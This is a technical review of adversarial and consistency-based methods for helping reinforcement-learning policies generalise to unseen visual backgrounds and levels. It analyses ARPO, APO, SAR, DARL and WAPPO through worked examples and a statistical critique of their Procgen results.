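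Rahman and Xue set $\lambda_{cls} = 1$ and $\lambda_{rec} = 10$, as Choi and colleagues did for faces. They chose $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 20$ as a compromise, reporting that larger values of $\beta$ raised test performance but slightly lowered training performance.

### One frame through the pipeline

Suppose the policy is playing a game with a grey background and, for one frame, gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1. The ResNet turns the frame into 1,000 numbers, which the mixture model uses to assign the frame to cluster 1. The program picks one of the other two clusters at random, say cluster 3, where most frames are blue. The generator redraws the frame in blue, and the policy now gives left and right 0.5 each. The generator also translates the blue frame back to cluster 1 for comparison with the original.

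The table shows how the frame would affect the generator's loss, using made-up but plausible values for the discriminator's outputs and the reconstruction error.

| Term | Result for this frame | Contribution to the generator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Score of 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Target cluster | Probability of 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Reconstruction | Average error of 0.02 per colour value | 0.2 |
| Change of action | Divergence of 0.37 | −7.4 |

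The policy's loss rises by the same 7.4, so its update moves the two sets of probabilities closer together, while the generator's update pushes them further apart.

In this example, the divergence affects the generator's loss far more than the terms that protect the image do. Raising the divergence by another 0.1 would lower the loss by 2, enough to offset a fall in the target-cluster probability from 0.8 to 0.11. Choi and colleagues chose their weights for a generator without a divergence term.

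The balance also depends on whether the code averages or sums the reconstruction error over the image. The table assumes averaging, which is common in practice, but the formula as written is a sum. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values, so summing would raise the contribution from 0.2 to about 2,500. If the generator permanently erases a ball of four pixels, the penalty is at most 0.01 with averaging and at most 120 with summing. With averaging, the reconstruction loss would do little to stop the generator from erasing a small object that affects the policy's action.

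### When the background and the situation go together

ARPO's losses can fail in the case the method is meant for, where a background always appears with the same action. In the two-weight example, the frames form a blue cluster with exits on the right and a brown cluster with exits on the left. The generator has to turn a blue frame into a brown one, and it could either change only the background or also move the exit.

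| At weights (1, 1) | Change the background only | Change the background and the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Do such frames exist in training? | No | Yes |
| Fits the target cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Original recoverable | Yes | Yes |
| Divergence | 0.33 | 1.52 |

Every real brown frame has its exit on the left, so the discriminator can learn to reject a brown frame with an exit on the right. The generator avoids this by moving the exit to the left. This adds nothing to the reconstruction loss, because the generator can move the exit back when it reverses the translation, and it produces a much larger divergence. None of the four terms favours the translation that changes only the background.

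A generator that moves the exit acts like the adversary in the previous section that could flip both inputs, so the consistency penalty no longer favours the policy that follows the exit.

The generator's structure may give some protection that the losses do not. StarGAN's generator is convolutional, so recolouring a region is probably easier for it than moving an object across the screen. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) lists a restriction to local changes among StarGAN's weaknesses, but that restriction could help here. Some training frames may also go against the correlation. If the exit is on the right in a tenth of the brown frames, the discriminator should be less likely to reject such a frame.

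Clusters can also form around game situations rather than scenery. If one cluster contains screens crowded with enemies and another contains empty ones, translating an image from the first to the second removes enemies. Rahman and Xue acknowledge a version of this problem. They expect Thinker to have difficulty when levels differ mainly in structure, such as the layout of a maze.

They tested Thinker on Maze with 3, 5 and 10 clusters, and test performance fell as the number rose. They suggest that with many clusters the generator overfits to each one and starts to alter essential parts of the image. On Climber, however, ARPO's test performance improved with more clusters. They suggest that a wider choice of styles gives the policy harder challenges. Either explanation could be right, but each comes from one game, and the two methods use the redrawn frames differently. A user therefore has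 little guidance on how many clusters to choose for a new game.

### Styles and situations outside the clusters

The generator learns its styles from training frames. If no training frame has a red background, the discriminator can learn to treat red as a sign of a redrawn image, and the adversarial loss discourages the generator from using red. MixStyle has a similar limit. Rahman and Xue say that redrawn frames correspond to ones that could appear in testing. This is reasonable if the test levels use familiar backgrounds in new combinations, but less so for the Distracting Control Suite, where the test videos are new.

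The generator also has few ways to redraw a frame within the training styles. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* describes StarGAN as learning one fixed mapping for each target style, and its successor, StarGAN v2, as adding codes that allow several versions of a style. With three clusters, an ARPO generator can therefore redraw a frame in only two ways at any point in training. The adversary can improve each redrawing over time, but the program picks the target style at random, even if the other style would change the policy's action much more.

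Early frames may not represent later play. Thinker collects its frames with a random policy, and Rahman and Xue warn that this policy has to explore enough to produce a varied set. In a platform game, random play may rarely reach the later obstacles. ARPO fits its clusters only at the start. When a better policy gets further, the mixture model still assigns each new frame to one of the three old clusters, even if the frame fits none of them well. If the discriminator's real images come only from early play, it could also learn to treat an enemy that appears only late in a level as a sign of a fake, which would reward the generator for erasing the enemy.

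Rahman and Xue note that ARPO can also have the opposite problem, when the training frames look too much alike to form useful clusters and the generator poses little challenge. They reply that ordinary reinforcement learning often does well in such cases because the test environment looks the same too. Their reply depends on that similarity, and they note that a policy trained this way may fail after a slight change.

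### Content that survives without being visible

A low reconstruction loss does not prove that the redrawn frame still shows everything in the original. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied an earlier translation network with the same kind of loss. They trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, using about 1,000 of each. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared precisely in the reconstructed photograph.

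The network had encoded the dots in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. Increasing the contrast of the map made them visible. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the encoded information.

An ARPO generator could likewise paint over an enemy, encode its position in faint variations, and restore it when translating the frame back. The reconstruction loss would be low even though nobody could see the enemy in the redrawn frame.

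Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to the difference in detail between photographs and maps, since many photographs correspond to the same map. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives a similar explanation, calling the hiding a loophole because a map has no room to show a photograph's details openly. Two clusters of game frames probably differ less in detail than photographs and maps do. But if one cluster has busy backgrounds and the other has plain ones, the generator still has to store the busy background somewhere to recover it.

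Hiding is also hard to prevent. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes attempts to disrupt the hidden signal in a face-editing network by flipping, recolouring, rotating or shifting images as part of the cycle loss. The network still hid information. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces lacked fine detail.

The divergence term can also push ARPO's generator toward faint patterns. The attack on Pong in the previous section showed that a pattern too faint to notice can ruin a policy's play. A generator that produced such a pattern could raise the divergence without changing the background colour. Training would then make the policy resistant to faint noise rather than to changes in scenery. Sample pictures cannot rule this out, because the pattern would be invisible in them.

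### The sample translations

In the samples Rahman and Xue published from four Procgen games, the generator keeps most of the scene but changes the background colour and the texture of objects that matter in the game. They present this as a style change that preserves meaning.

That is fair where Procgen itself varies an object's artwork between levels. But in FruitBot, the player has to collect fruit and avoid other objects, so a new texture could make a harmful object look like fruit. The consistency penalty would then teach the policy to treat harmful objects and fruit alike. A few sample frames do not show how often this happens. People could test this directly by labelling the objects in original and redrawn frames and counting how often the labels differ.

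In the samples from the Distracting Control Suite, a robot walks in front of a video. The generator preserves the robot's pose but turns parts of the background black. Rahman and Xue suggest that the game between policy and generator may be recovering the true state by removing parts of the image irrelevant to reward.

Another set of samples gives a reason to doubt this. When the generator translated frames back into their own cluster, which should have required no changes, parts of the image still turned black. Rahman and Xue think that the divergence term may be interfering with the cycle-consistency loss. If so, the generator blacks out parts of the image because the larger change in action outweighs the penalty for damaging the image. The generator's loss contains no reward term, so nothing in it directly distinguishes irrelevant regions from relevant ones. Covering the background may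 still help, as the random black rectangles in cutout augmentation sometimes do, but it doesn't show the policy a new background.

They also tracked the divergence during training on four Procgen games. It started near zero, which they attribute to the policy and generator behaving randomly or to the policy giving the same action for every image. It rose as the policy learned, then levelled off in BigFish and fell in Jumper and Climber. In FruitBot it began rising again near the end, which they suggest could explain why the test score dropped late in training.

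They propose using the divergence to detect this kind of failure. A late rise could mean that the policy has begun to depend on scenery, or that the generator has begun to alter fruit and obstacles, in which case the policy is right to respond. It is impossible to tell which from the divergence alone. A fall is no easier to interpret, for the reasons in the previous section.

### Human assumptions in the clustering

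Rahman and Xue describe the clustering as unsupervised because nobody labels the frames. Xie and Zhang object that it still brings in human assumptions. The Gaussian mixture model has biases about what forms a group, and researchers usually choose the number of clusters by trial and error. The ResNet's features were also learned from photographs that people sorted into categories.

The objection is correct, but a method without clusters would need some other way to decide what counts as style. Clustering at least produces groups that a researcher can inspect before training. If one group contains mostly crowded screens, the researcher can change the features or the number of clusters.

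Xie and Zhang also object that an image generator adds settings and training time and needs a carefully designed architecture. They instead alter the policy's internal features directly, so they don't need to generate a convincing image.

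## Adversaries that act on state vectors, feature statistics and encoders

An adversary can alter the numbers that describe a robot's state, the statistics of a network's internal features, or the network that computes those features, instead of producing an image. This removes the need for an image generator, but it also removes the loss terms that kept ARPO's redrawn frames recognisable. Each method therefore needs another way to limit its adversary, and that limit influences which features the policy learns to ignore.

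### A perturber for state vectors

Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present APO, a method for simulated robots whose policies receive a vector of numbers instead of an image. A network called the perturber takes the vector $x$ and outputs an altered vector $x'$. The perturber and the policy minimise these losses:

$$L_{\text{perturber}} = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 - \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x')\big]$$

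$$L_{\text{policy}} = L_\pi + \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x')\big]$$

Here $L_\pi$ is the PPO loss. Each round updates the policy and then the perturber. Unlike in ARPO, neither divergence has an adjustable weight.

By default, APO also multiplies each observation by a random number between 0.6 and 1.2 before passing it to the two networks. APO therefore combines an adversary with a random augmentation. The augmentation can change content too, since a joint angle of 0.5 can become anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

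ARPO treats a change as irrelevant if it affects only style, even if the change is large, while APO treats a change as irrelevant if it is small, whichever number it affects. APO's rule makes sense for sensor error, because a robot should not change its action completely when one joint angle moves by a hundredth of a radian. But like the size limits in research on attacks, the rule does not separate useful numbers from useless ones. APO's squared distance also adds quantities in different units, so which changes count as small depends on how the program scales them.

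The two-weight policy takes as inputs the exit $s$ and the background $b$, which always agree in training. With weights (2, 0), moving the exit input from 1 to 0 brings the policy to 50–50. This adds 1 to the perturber's loss through the distance and subtracts only 0.33 through the divergence. Flipping the exit input to −1 adds 4 and subtracts 1.52. No other change lowers the loss either, and the same is true for weights (1, 1) and (0, 2). The perturber therefore minimizes its loss by leaving the input unchanged, so the consistency penalty is zero whether the policy uses the exit, the background or both.

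Robots usually have continuous actions, which changes the calculation. Suppose the policy draws its action from a bell curve with mean $w_1 s + w_2 b$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The most effective change of length $d$ is in the direction of the weights, and the perturber's loss becomes

$$d^2\left(1 - \frac{w_1^2 + w_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is below $2\sigma^2$, the best perturbation is again zero. Above $2\sigma^2$, every increase in $d$ lowers the loss, so the perturbation grows without limit. In a real network, the effect on the action may level off and stop this growth. But as PPO reduces $\sigma$ during training, the perturber could still switch from changing almost nothing to changing a great deal, and APO's loss has no weight to control this.

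The threshold also favours the wrong policy. With a variance of 1.5, the threshold is 3. The policy with weights (1, 1) has a sum of squares of 2, so the perturber does not attack it. The policy with weights (2, 0), which follows only the exit, has a sum of squares of 4, so the perturber attacks it. Both policies produce the same action in training. Squared distance favours spreading the weight over every input that carries the same information. This is sensible when each input has its own random error, but harmful when one of them will stop being reliable.

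One of Rahman and Xue's experiments is closer to the sensor-error case. They extended the state vectors of three robots to 32 numbers with noisy copies of the original numbers, each made by adding a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The exact values are still in the vector, and using the copies makes a policy's actions noisier, so ordinary reward already discourages it. The copies have the same relation to the originals throughout, and the published returns come from the training tasks. The experiment therefore measures how well APO learns with noisy extra inputs, but does not test whether it removes a feature that fails later.

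### Changes that work against the reward

The divergence ignores whether a change of action is harmful. Zhang and Guo (2021), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, search for harmful changes more directly. Their method has no adversary network. It takes a stored frame $o_t$, in which the policy took action $a_t$ and received $r_t$, and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent to find

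$$\hat{o}_t = \arg\min_o \; \log \pi(a_t \mid o)\,\big(r_t - V(o)\big) + \gamma\,\lVert o - o_t \rVert^2$$

The factor $r_t - V(o)$ estimates the advantage. Here $\gamma$ is the weight on distance, not the discount factor, and is set to 0.01. The search takes at most 50 steps.

If the action turned out well, the search looks for a nearby image in which the policy is less likely to take it. If the action turned out badly, the search looks for one that makes it more likely. For example, when the advantage is 2 and the action's probability is 0.88, the first term is −0.25, and an image that lowers the probability to 0.5 reduces the term to −1.39. When two ways around a rock are equally good, the advantage is close to zero, so the search gains little from making the policy switch between them, whereas a divergence-based adversary does gain from that switch.

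The first term is still only a proxy for return. It also falls when the value estimate $V(o)$ falls, because the logarithm is negative. The search can therefore partly favor images that make the value estimate wrong without making the policy act any worse.

An advantage of this objective is that the search can start from the original frame, because Zhang and Guo's first term usually has a nonzero gradient there. The divergence has zero gradient there, so a generator that changes nothing can get stuck.

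After 50 rounds of ordinary PPO, the method replaces a random half of the frames in each sequence with their altered versions. It keeps the original actions and rewards, recalculates the advantages, and trains on the result with PPO, without a consistency penalty. The method resembles RAD and shares the risk that the stored action no longer suits the altered frame.

PPO's clipping should cause less trouble here than it does for RAD. If the program divides the action's probability on the altered frame by its old probability on the original, the ratio does not start at 1. But the search lowers the ratio for actions with positive advantage and raises it for actions with negative advantage. PPO clips in neither case, so both kinds of frame still contribute a gradient.

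The squared distance causes the same difficulty as in APO. If we ignore the value function, the search changes each input in proportion to its weight. For the two-weight policy at (1, 0.5), where the exit has more influence, it might lower the exit input from 1 to 0.6 and the background input from 1 to 0.8. PPO's next update is proportional to the inputs, so it raises the background's weight faster than the exit's. The opposite happens at (0.5, 1), and a policy at (1, 1) stays balanced, so the method pushes the policy towards using both features equally.

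The distance term also restrains the search more when colours are stored on a larger scale. Changing all 12,288 colour values of a Procgen frame by one brightness step adds about 0.002 to the objective if the program stores colours between 0 and 1, and about 123 if it stores them between 0 and 255.

Zhang and Guo also test a version with mixup, which overlays pairs of frames and blends their rewards and advantages. The blended frame keeps the action of one of the two frames, chosen at random. Mixup can break correlations that the adversarial search leaves in place, so this version's results do not isolate the adversary's effect.

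### A generator for the style of features

SAR alters internal features and has no penalty on distance. An encoder first turns a frame into a stack of feature channels $z$. Like MixStyle, the method treats the mean $\mu(z)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ of each channel as style, but a trained generator supplies the new values:

$$z_{\text{adv}} = \gamma_{\text{adv}}(z)\,\frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \beta_{\text{adv}}(z)$$

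For each channel, the generator chooses a spread $\gamma_{\text{adv}}$ and a mean $\beta_{\text{adv}}$, and applies them at every position in the image.

A second branch gives the features the style of another frame $z'$ in the batch:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = \sigma(z')\,\frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} + \mu(z')$$

Lee and colleagues describe the divergence as comparing the original and altered features, but their pseudocode replaces the original features with the mixed ones before computing it. The pseudocode therefore computes $\mathrm{KL}[\pi(\cdot \mid z_{\text{mix}})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid z_{\text{adv}})]$, which compares two altered versions of the frame. The policy minimises it with weight $\lambda$, and the generator maximises it with weight $\lambda'$.

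The value function has its own consistency penalty, $\kappa\,(V(z) - V(z_{\text{adv}}))^2$, where $\kappa$ is a weight, which has the same form as the value penalty in DrAC. Without this penalty, the value function could give very different estimates for the same situation in two styles, which would make training less stable.

### What SAR's generator can change in a picture

The three colour channels of a picture can stand in for feature channels. Suppose a white spaceship, with red, green and blue values of (1, 1, 1), flies in front of a blue background with values of (0, 0, 1). The generator can turn the background brown by changing its values to (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). It can change the background's red and green values while keeping the ship's at 1. But the ship and the background start with the same blue value, so they must end with the same one. The ship becomes (1, 1, 0.2), which is yellow.

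In this example, the generator can change colour and contrast throughout the picture, and can produce colours found in no training frame. It cannot move the ship, rotate the camera, repaint only the left half, or add a new shape to the background. A video background can recolour one part of the picture and introduce new shapes, so SAR's alterations imitate it poorly. Deeper feature channels respond to more than colour, but the same restriction applies to each channel.

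This restriction is close to what the two-weight example needs. Suppose one channel marks the exit. Its values at the left and right positions are (0, 1) when the exit is on the right and (1, 0) when it is on the left. The mean and standard deviation are 0.5 in both cases, so they don't depend on which side the exit is on. A second channel holds the background colour and is 1 everywhere for blue and −1 everywhere for brown, so its mean does depend on the colour. Changing the means therefore changes the background and leaves the exit on the same side.

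Changing the spread is more dangerous. If the generator sets $\gamma_{\text{adv}}$ to zero for the exit channel, both positions become 0.5 and the exit disappears. A policy with weights (2, 0) then chooses the right action with probability 0.50 instead of 0.88, which gives a divergence of 0.33. A negative $\gamma_{\text{adv}}$ would move the exit to the other side. The formula allows both values, and the generator's loss contains only the divergence, whereas ARPO's generator also has a reconstruction term that penalises lost content. A positive lower limit on $\gamma_{\text{adv}}$ would be a simple safeguard.

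Much of the benefit may come from the mixing branch. In the example, mixing gives a frame with the exit on the right a brown background about half the time. If PPO trains on the mixed features, as the pseudocode suggests, the background no longer predicts where the exit is, so the policy gives it no weight on average, even without an adversary. The adversary adds styles that the batch lacks, such as a bright red background. Training on mixed features could also cause the same mismatch in PPO's probability ratio as in RAD, because the policy chose its actions before the mixing.

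### Two agents that alter each other's encoders

Xie and Zhang have no separate perturber or generator. They train two agents with the same structure, each with an encoder $\psi$ that turns observations into features and a policy network $\pi$ that turns features into action probabilities. Each agent collects its own data. In agent 1's turn, both encoders process a frame $o$ from its data, and the method computes

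$$D_{\text{own}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_1(\cdot \mid \psi_1(o))\,\|\,\pi_1(\cdot \mid \psi_2(o))\big]$$

$$D_{\text{other}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_2(\cdot \mid \psi_2(o))\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid \psi_1(o))\big]$$

The first term measures how much agent 1's action changes when its policy network receives features from agent 2's encoder. The second measures the reverse for agent 2. Agent 1's total loss is

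$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,(D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{other}})$$

with $\alpha = 1$. Minimising it makes agent 1 steadier under the exchange of encoders and agent 2 less steady. The update changes both encoders and agent 1's policy network, while agent 2's policy network stays frozen. The agents then swap roles.

The update to agent 2's encoder does not account for agent 2's reward, since $L_{\text{RL}}$ uses only agent 1's returns. One agent can therefore damage features the other needs, and the other has to repair them in its own turn. The loss puts no upper limit on $D_{\text{other}}$. The main restraint is each agent's own training, which repeatedly pulls its encoder back towards features that earn reward.

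The two terms can also nearly cancel if the policy networks are identical, because both terms then compare the same two sets of action probabilities, in opposite orders. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from one encoder and 0.5 each from the other, the terms are 0.37 and 0.51. Their difference is only −0.14, although the encoders lead to very different behaviour. The method therefore depends on the policy networks staying different enough to prevent this cancellation.

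### Whether encoders differ in irrelevant features

Xie and Zhang use the difference between two encoders in place of a difference in appearance. This would work if the encoders represented task-relevant features the same way and scenery differently, but neither is guaranteed.

Two encoders can represent the same fact in different ways. Suppose the first outputs $s$ for the exit and the second outputs $-s$. The first policy network multiplies its input by 2 and the second by −2, so both agents follow the exit and ignore the background. Exchanging the encoders reverses both agents' actions, and both divergences are 1.52 even though neither agent relies on an irrelevant feature.

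Conversely, if both encoders output the background $b$ and both policy networks follow it, the exchange changes nothing, so both divergences are zero. Both agents will still fail when the background flips.

The method has a more basic problem when the background always agrees with the exit. It computes both divergences on unaltered training frames, where an encoder that reads the exit and one that reads the background give the same output. The loss is the same for both, so it cannot favour the one that reads the exit. APO and SAR at least produce inputs or features that do not occur in training.

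The case for the method is stronger when the misleading details do not always match the right action. Suppose several background details each match it in nine levels out of ten, but fail in different levels. Two encoders with different starting weights may pick up different details. They then disagree in the levels where one detail fails, and $D_{\text{own}}$ discourages each policy network from relying on a detail that only one encoder detects. Features that matter in every level are more likely to appear in both encoders. This could plausibly improve generalisation, but only if the encoders use similar codes for the features they share, and $D_{\text{other}}$ pushes the encoders apart.

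Xie and Zhang's evidence is the agents' returns, which can show that the max-min game improves performance but not that the two encoders differ only in how they represent scenery. A direct test would swap the backgrounds of some frames, move the enemies in others, and compare how the encoders respond.

### Discriminators that identify the background

An older approach leaves the observation unchanged and trains the encoder to remove information about the observation's source. In *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021) trained robot-control policies, known as DARL agents, in four environments with different static backgrounds. Each frame is labeled with its background. A discriminator predicts the label from the encoder's features, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

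A gradient reversal layer between the two networks lets one backward pass train both. The layer passes features forward unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, so the update that improves the discriminator's prediction also changes the encoder to make the prediction worse. The combined loss is

$$L = L_Q + \beta\,L_D, \qquad L_D = -\ln P_D(y \mid \psi(o))$$

where $L_Q$ is the value function's loss in SAC, the underlying algorithm, and $P_D(y \mid \psi(o))$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct background $y$. Because early predictions are noisy, $\lambda$ rises from 0 towards 1 over the first million steps. It reaches 0.46 after 100,000 steps and 0.99 after 500,000. The policy's own loss does not update the encoder.

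If the features contain nothing about the background, the best the discriminator can do is give each of the four labels a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. But a high loss does not prove that the features contain nothing about the background, because a weak discriminator can miss information that is there. The encoder can also raise the loss by making the discriminator confidently wrong for a time, which requires information about the background. A separate classifier trained to predict the background from the finished features would be a better check.

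DARL tries to remove all information about the background, whether or not the policy uses it, while APO and SAR penalise a feature only if changing it alters the policy's action.

The labels in DARL play the same role as the clusters in ARPO, and they fail in a similar way when the background is correlated with the situation. In the two-weight example, blue frames always have an exit on the right. A discriminator can identify the colour from the exit alone, so the encoder has to discard the exit as well as the colour. If one level in ten breaks the correlation, a discriminator that uses only the exit is still right 90% of the time. Its loss is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the reversed gradient still pushes the encoder to remove the exit, the most useful feature.

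Li and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the same robot task with every background. In Procgen, the level's number would be an obvious label, but each level also has its own layout, so features that contain no information about the level would have to leave out the shape of its maze.

### Aligning features with a target environment

Roy and Konidaris (2021), in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, use a similar idea when the target environment is known, such as a real robot after training in simulation. Their method, WAPPO, trains a policy with rewards in one source environment. It also uses 5,000 observations from the target environment, which have no rewards or matching source frames. The only labels it needs are whether each observation comes from the source or the target.

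WAPPO's adversary estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features. This is the average distance one would have to move the features of one set to turn it into the other. A network $f$, called the critic, gives each feature vector a score, and the estimated distance is

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{source}}\big[f(\psi(o))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{target}}\big[f(\psi(o))\big]$$

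Training maximizes this difference while limiting how steeply $f$ can change. The encoder is then trained to reduce the difference while PPO trains the policy to earn reward in the source environment. The total loss is $L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{Conf}}$, where $L_{\text{Conf}}$ brings the two sets together.

The Wasserstein distance gives the encoder a useful gradient even when the source and target features do not overlap. If every source feature is at 0 and every target feature is at 3, the distance is 3, and it falls to 2 when the target features move to 2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ordinary generative adversarial networks approximately minimise, is ln 2 in both cases.

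Matching source and target features makes sense only if the two sets of frames contain similar situations. Roy and Konidaris assume that the environments share their states, rules and rewards, and they modified Procgen so that only its appearance differed between source and target. The frames may still come from different stages of play. For example, the target frames may come from a random policy that keeps dropping a pole, while the trained source policy holds its pole upright. Perfectly matched features would then represent fallen poles in the target as upright ones. Roy and Konidaris criticise an earlier method for matching individual frames that have different underlying states, but WAPPO can similarly mismatch whole sets of frames.

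WAPPO is also not zero-shot by the definition used here, because it trains on images from its test environment. DARL uses no images from its test backgrounds, but its encoder may learn to ignore only the four backgrounds it trains on.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Xie and Zhang's is the only adversarial method described here that dates from after 2023. Other recent work still penalises inconsistency but gets its altered observations from different sources. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the policy's action probabilities on original and perturbed observations, again with KL divergence. It supports this with a bound on the difference in return between environments that differ only visually.

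*VIGOR* (2026) applies consistency to model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns to predict what happens next. It alters frames with image augmentation and encourages consistency in the encoder, the learned features and the predictions. Its review of earlier work includes DG2A, which alters images using saliency maps and Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator. A pretrained generator can add scenery that never appeared in training, which the training of ARPO's StarGAN does little to encourage. DG2A uses saliency maps instead of an adversary to help direct the changes, so it is limited by how well such maps show what a policy uses.

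| Method | What the adversary changes | What limits it | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO | The numbers in the state vector | Squared distance from the original | None |
| Policy-aware augmentation | The pixels of a stored frame | Squared distance and at most 50 search steps | None |
| SAR | The mean and spread of each feature channel | One shift and one scale per channel | None |
| Dual-agent method | Both agents' encoders | Each agent's need to earn reward | None |
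| DARL | The encoder's features, through a reversed gradient | The value function's loss | A background label for every training frame |
| WAPPO | The encoder's features, through the estimated distance | The PPO loss in the source environment | 5,000 target images without rewards |

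## Results on unseen levels and distractions

The experiments on these methods used different games, training budgets and numbers of runs. One study had no new test environments at all.

| Method | Training tasks | Steps | Runs per method | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPO | 16 Procgen games, 200 easy levels each | 20 million | 3 | All levels |
| SAR | 8 Procgen games, 200 easy levels each | 100 million | 3 | New levels |
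| Dual-agent method | 8 Procgen games, 500 hard levels each | 50 million | 3 | All levels |
| Thinker (no adversary) | 4 Procgen games, 200 easy levels each | 25 million | 5 | All levels |
| APO | 12 simulated robot tasks | 8 million | 10 | The training tasks |

ARPO trained for slightly fewer than the usual 25 million steps for Procgen's easy mode, which *Impoola* (2025) still recommends, while SAR trained for four times as long as usual. The dual-agent method trained for 50 million steps, a quarter of the hard-mode standard of 200 million that *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also gives. A short training run favours methods that learn quickly, whether or not they generalise better in the end.

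### A common scale for the scores

On Procgen's normalised scale, 0 is the score of a policy trained with its observations masked and 1 is the top score. For most games the top score follows from the rules. For StarPilot and FruitBot, Cobbe and colleagues used the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps with a larger batch, and they judged those policies very close to optimal.

A NeurIPS competition ranked its entries by the mean of these normalised scores. Its report, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), argues for the mean over the median because the games are of similar difficulty and a few are unlikely to dominate. This reasoning holds when scores are normalised by fixed ranges, but not when a study divides each score by PPO's, because a game in which PPO scores close to zero can then outweigh all the others.

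The normalised averages below were calculated from the published tables; the studies do not report them. They exclude Plunder, Ninja and BossFight, with a note in the text on whether including those games would raise or lower the result.

### What three training runs can establish

Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies because their starting weights and the random choices during play differ. The studies report the average over runs and usually the standard deviation.

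Suppose a new method and PPO each have three runs, and all three of the new method's scores are higher than all three of PPO's. If the method had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 20, since there are 20 equally likely ways to divide six scores into two groups of three. Over 16 games, the expected number of such results would be 0.8. With ten runs each, the chance per game would fall to 1 in 184,756.

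Small differences are also hard to detect. If both methods have the same standard deviation between runs, a t-test at the 5% level needs a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations with three runs each, 1.5 with five and 0.9 with ten. Three runs can reveal a large improvement or a collapse, but they cannot establish a difference of a few per cent in one game. Consistent results over many games can partly make up for having few runs.

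The number of test episodes matters too. In CoinRun, Jumper, Maze and Ninja, a policy earns 10 for finishing a level and nothing otherwise. Nearly every average that Lee and colleagues report for these games is a multiple of one third, as three runs of ten test episodes each would produce. They also timed ten episodes when measuring test speed. If so, SAR's 6.33 in Jumper is 19 successes out of 30, and PPO's 6.00 is 18. Even with identical runs, chance would give a score near 6 a standard error of about 0.9.

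Other studies test more thoroughly. Rahman and Xue tested Thinker on 128 episodes, and *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates once, at the end of training, on 100 parallel environments, normalising each run before averaging.

### ARPO on Procgen

Rahman and Xue compared ARPO with PPO and with RAD using coloured-cutout augmentation. All three used the same network and PPO settings. ARPO used no random augmentation. Each evaluation consisted of ten episodes. The table gives test scores for seven of the 16 games, with the standard deviation over three runs.

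| Game | ARPO | PPO | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | 5.46 ± 0.21 | 4.77 ± 0.13 | 4.54 ± 0.52 |
| Miner | 6.45 ± 0.33 | 5.95 ± 0.38 | 5.40 ± 0.33 |
| BigFish | 2.92 ± 0.73 | 2.24 ± 0.57 | 2.48 ± 0.55 |
| Maze | 5.37 ± 0.41 | 4.79 ± 0.35 | 5.49 ± 0.03 |
| CoinRun | 7.01 ± 0.97 | 8.53 ± 0.15 | 7.93 ± 0.26 |
| StarPilot | 21.86 ± 0.58 | 26.56 ± 4.00 | 27.28 ± 0.55 |
| BossFight | 2.88 ± 0.73 | 6.40 ± 1.30 | 7.17 ± 1.10 |

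ARPO beat both baselines in five of the 16 games, while PPO had the best score in seven and RAD in four. Compared with PPO alone, ARPO scored higher in seven games. Rahman and Xue describe ARPO as better than both baselines in almost half of the games, but five of 16 is less than a third.

Most of the differences are too small to confirm with three runs. In a t-test that allows for unequal variances, only two of the 16 comparisons with PPO are significant at the 5% level: ARPO's gain in CaveFlyer and its loss in BossFight. With 16 tests, about one should reach that level by chance.

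Averaging over the 13 games gives this:

| Normalised return | Training levels | All levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPO | 0.485 | 0.228 | 0.257 |
| PPO | 0.438 | 0.247 | 0.191 |
| RAD | 0.350 | 0.221 | 0.129 |

ARPO has the best training score and the largest gap between training and test scores. Its training score is 0.047 higher than PPO's, but its gap is 0.066 larger, so its test score is 0.019 lower. PPO also scored higher than ARPO on both the training and test levels of Plunder, Ninja and BossFight, so adding those games would reduce ARPO's training lead and keep PPO ahead on test levels.

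In Rahman and Xue's tables, the generalisation gap in raw score is larger for ARPO than for PPO in 14 of the 16 games, and larger than for RAD in all 16. This contradicts their conclusion that ARPO reduces the gap. In Miner, for example, ARPO raised the training score from 7.87 to 10.62 but the test score only from 5.95 to 6.45.

This is why papers should report training return separately from the gap between training and unseen levels. Removing spurious features should help mainly on new levels, and might even lower the training return. A higher training return suggests that the extra loss helped the network learn the task, perhaps by acting as a regulariser. That can be useful, but it is a different effect from removing spurious features.

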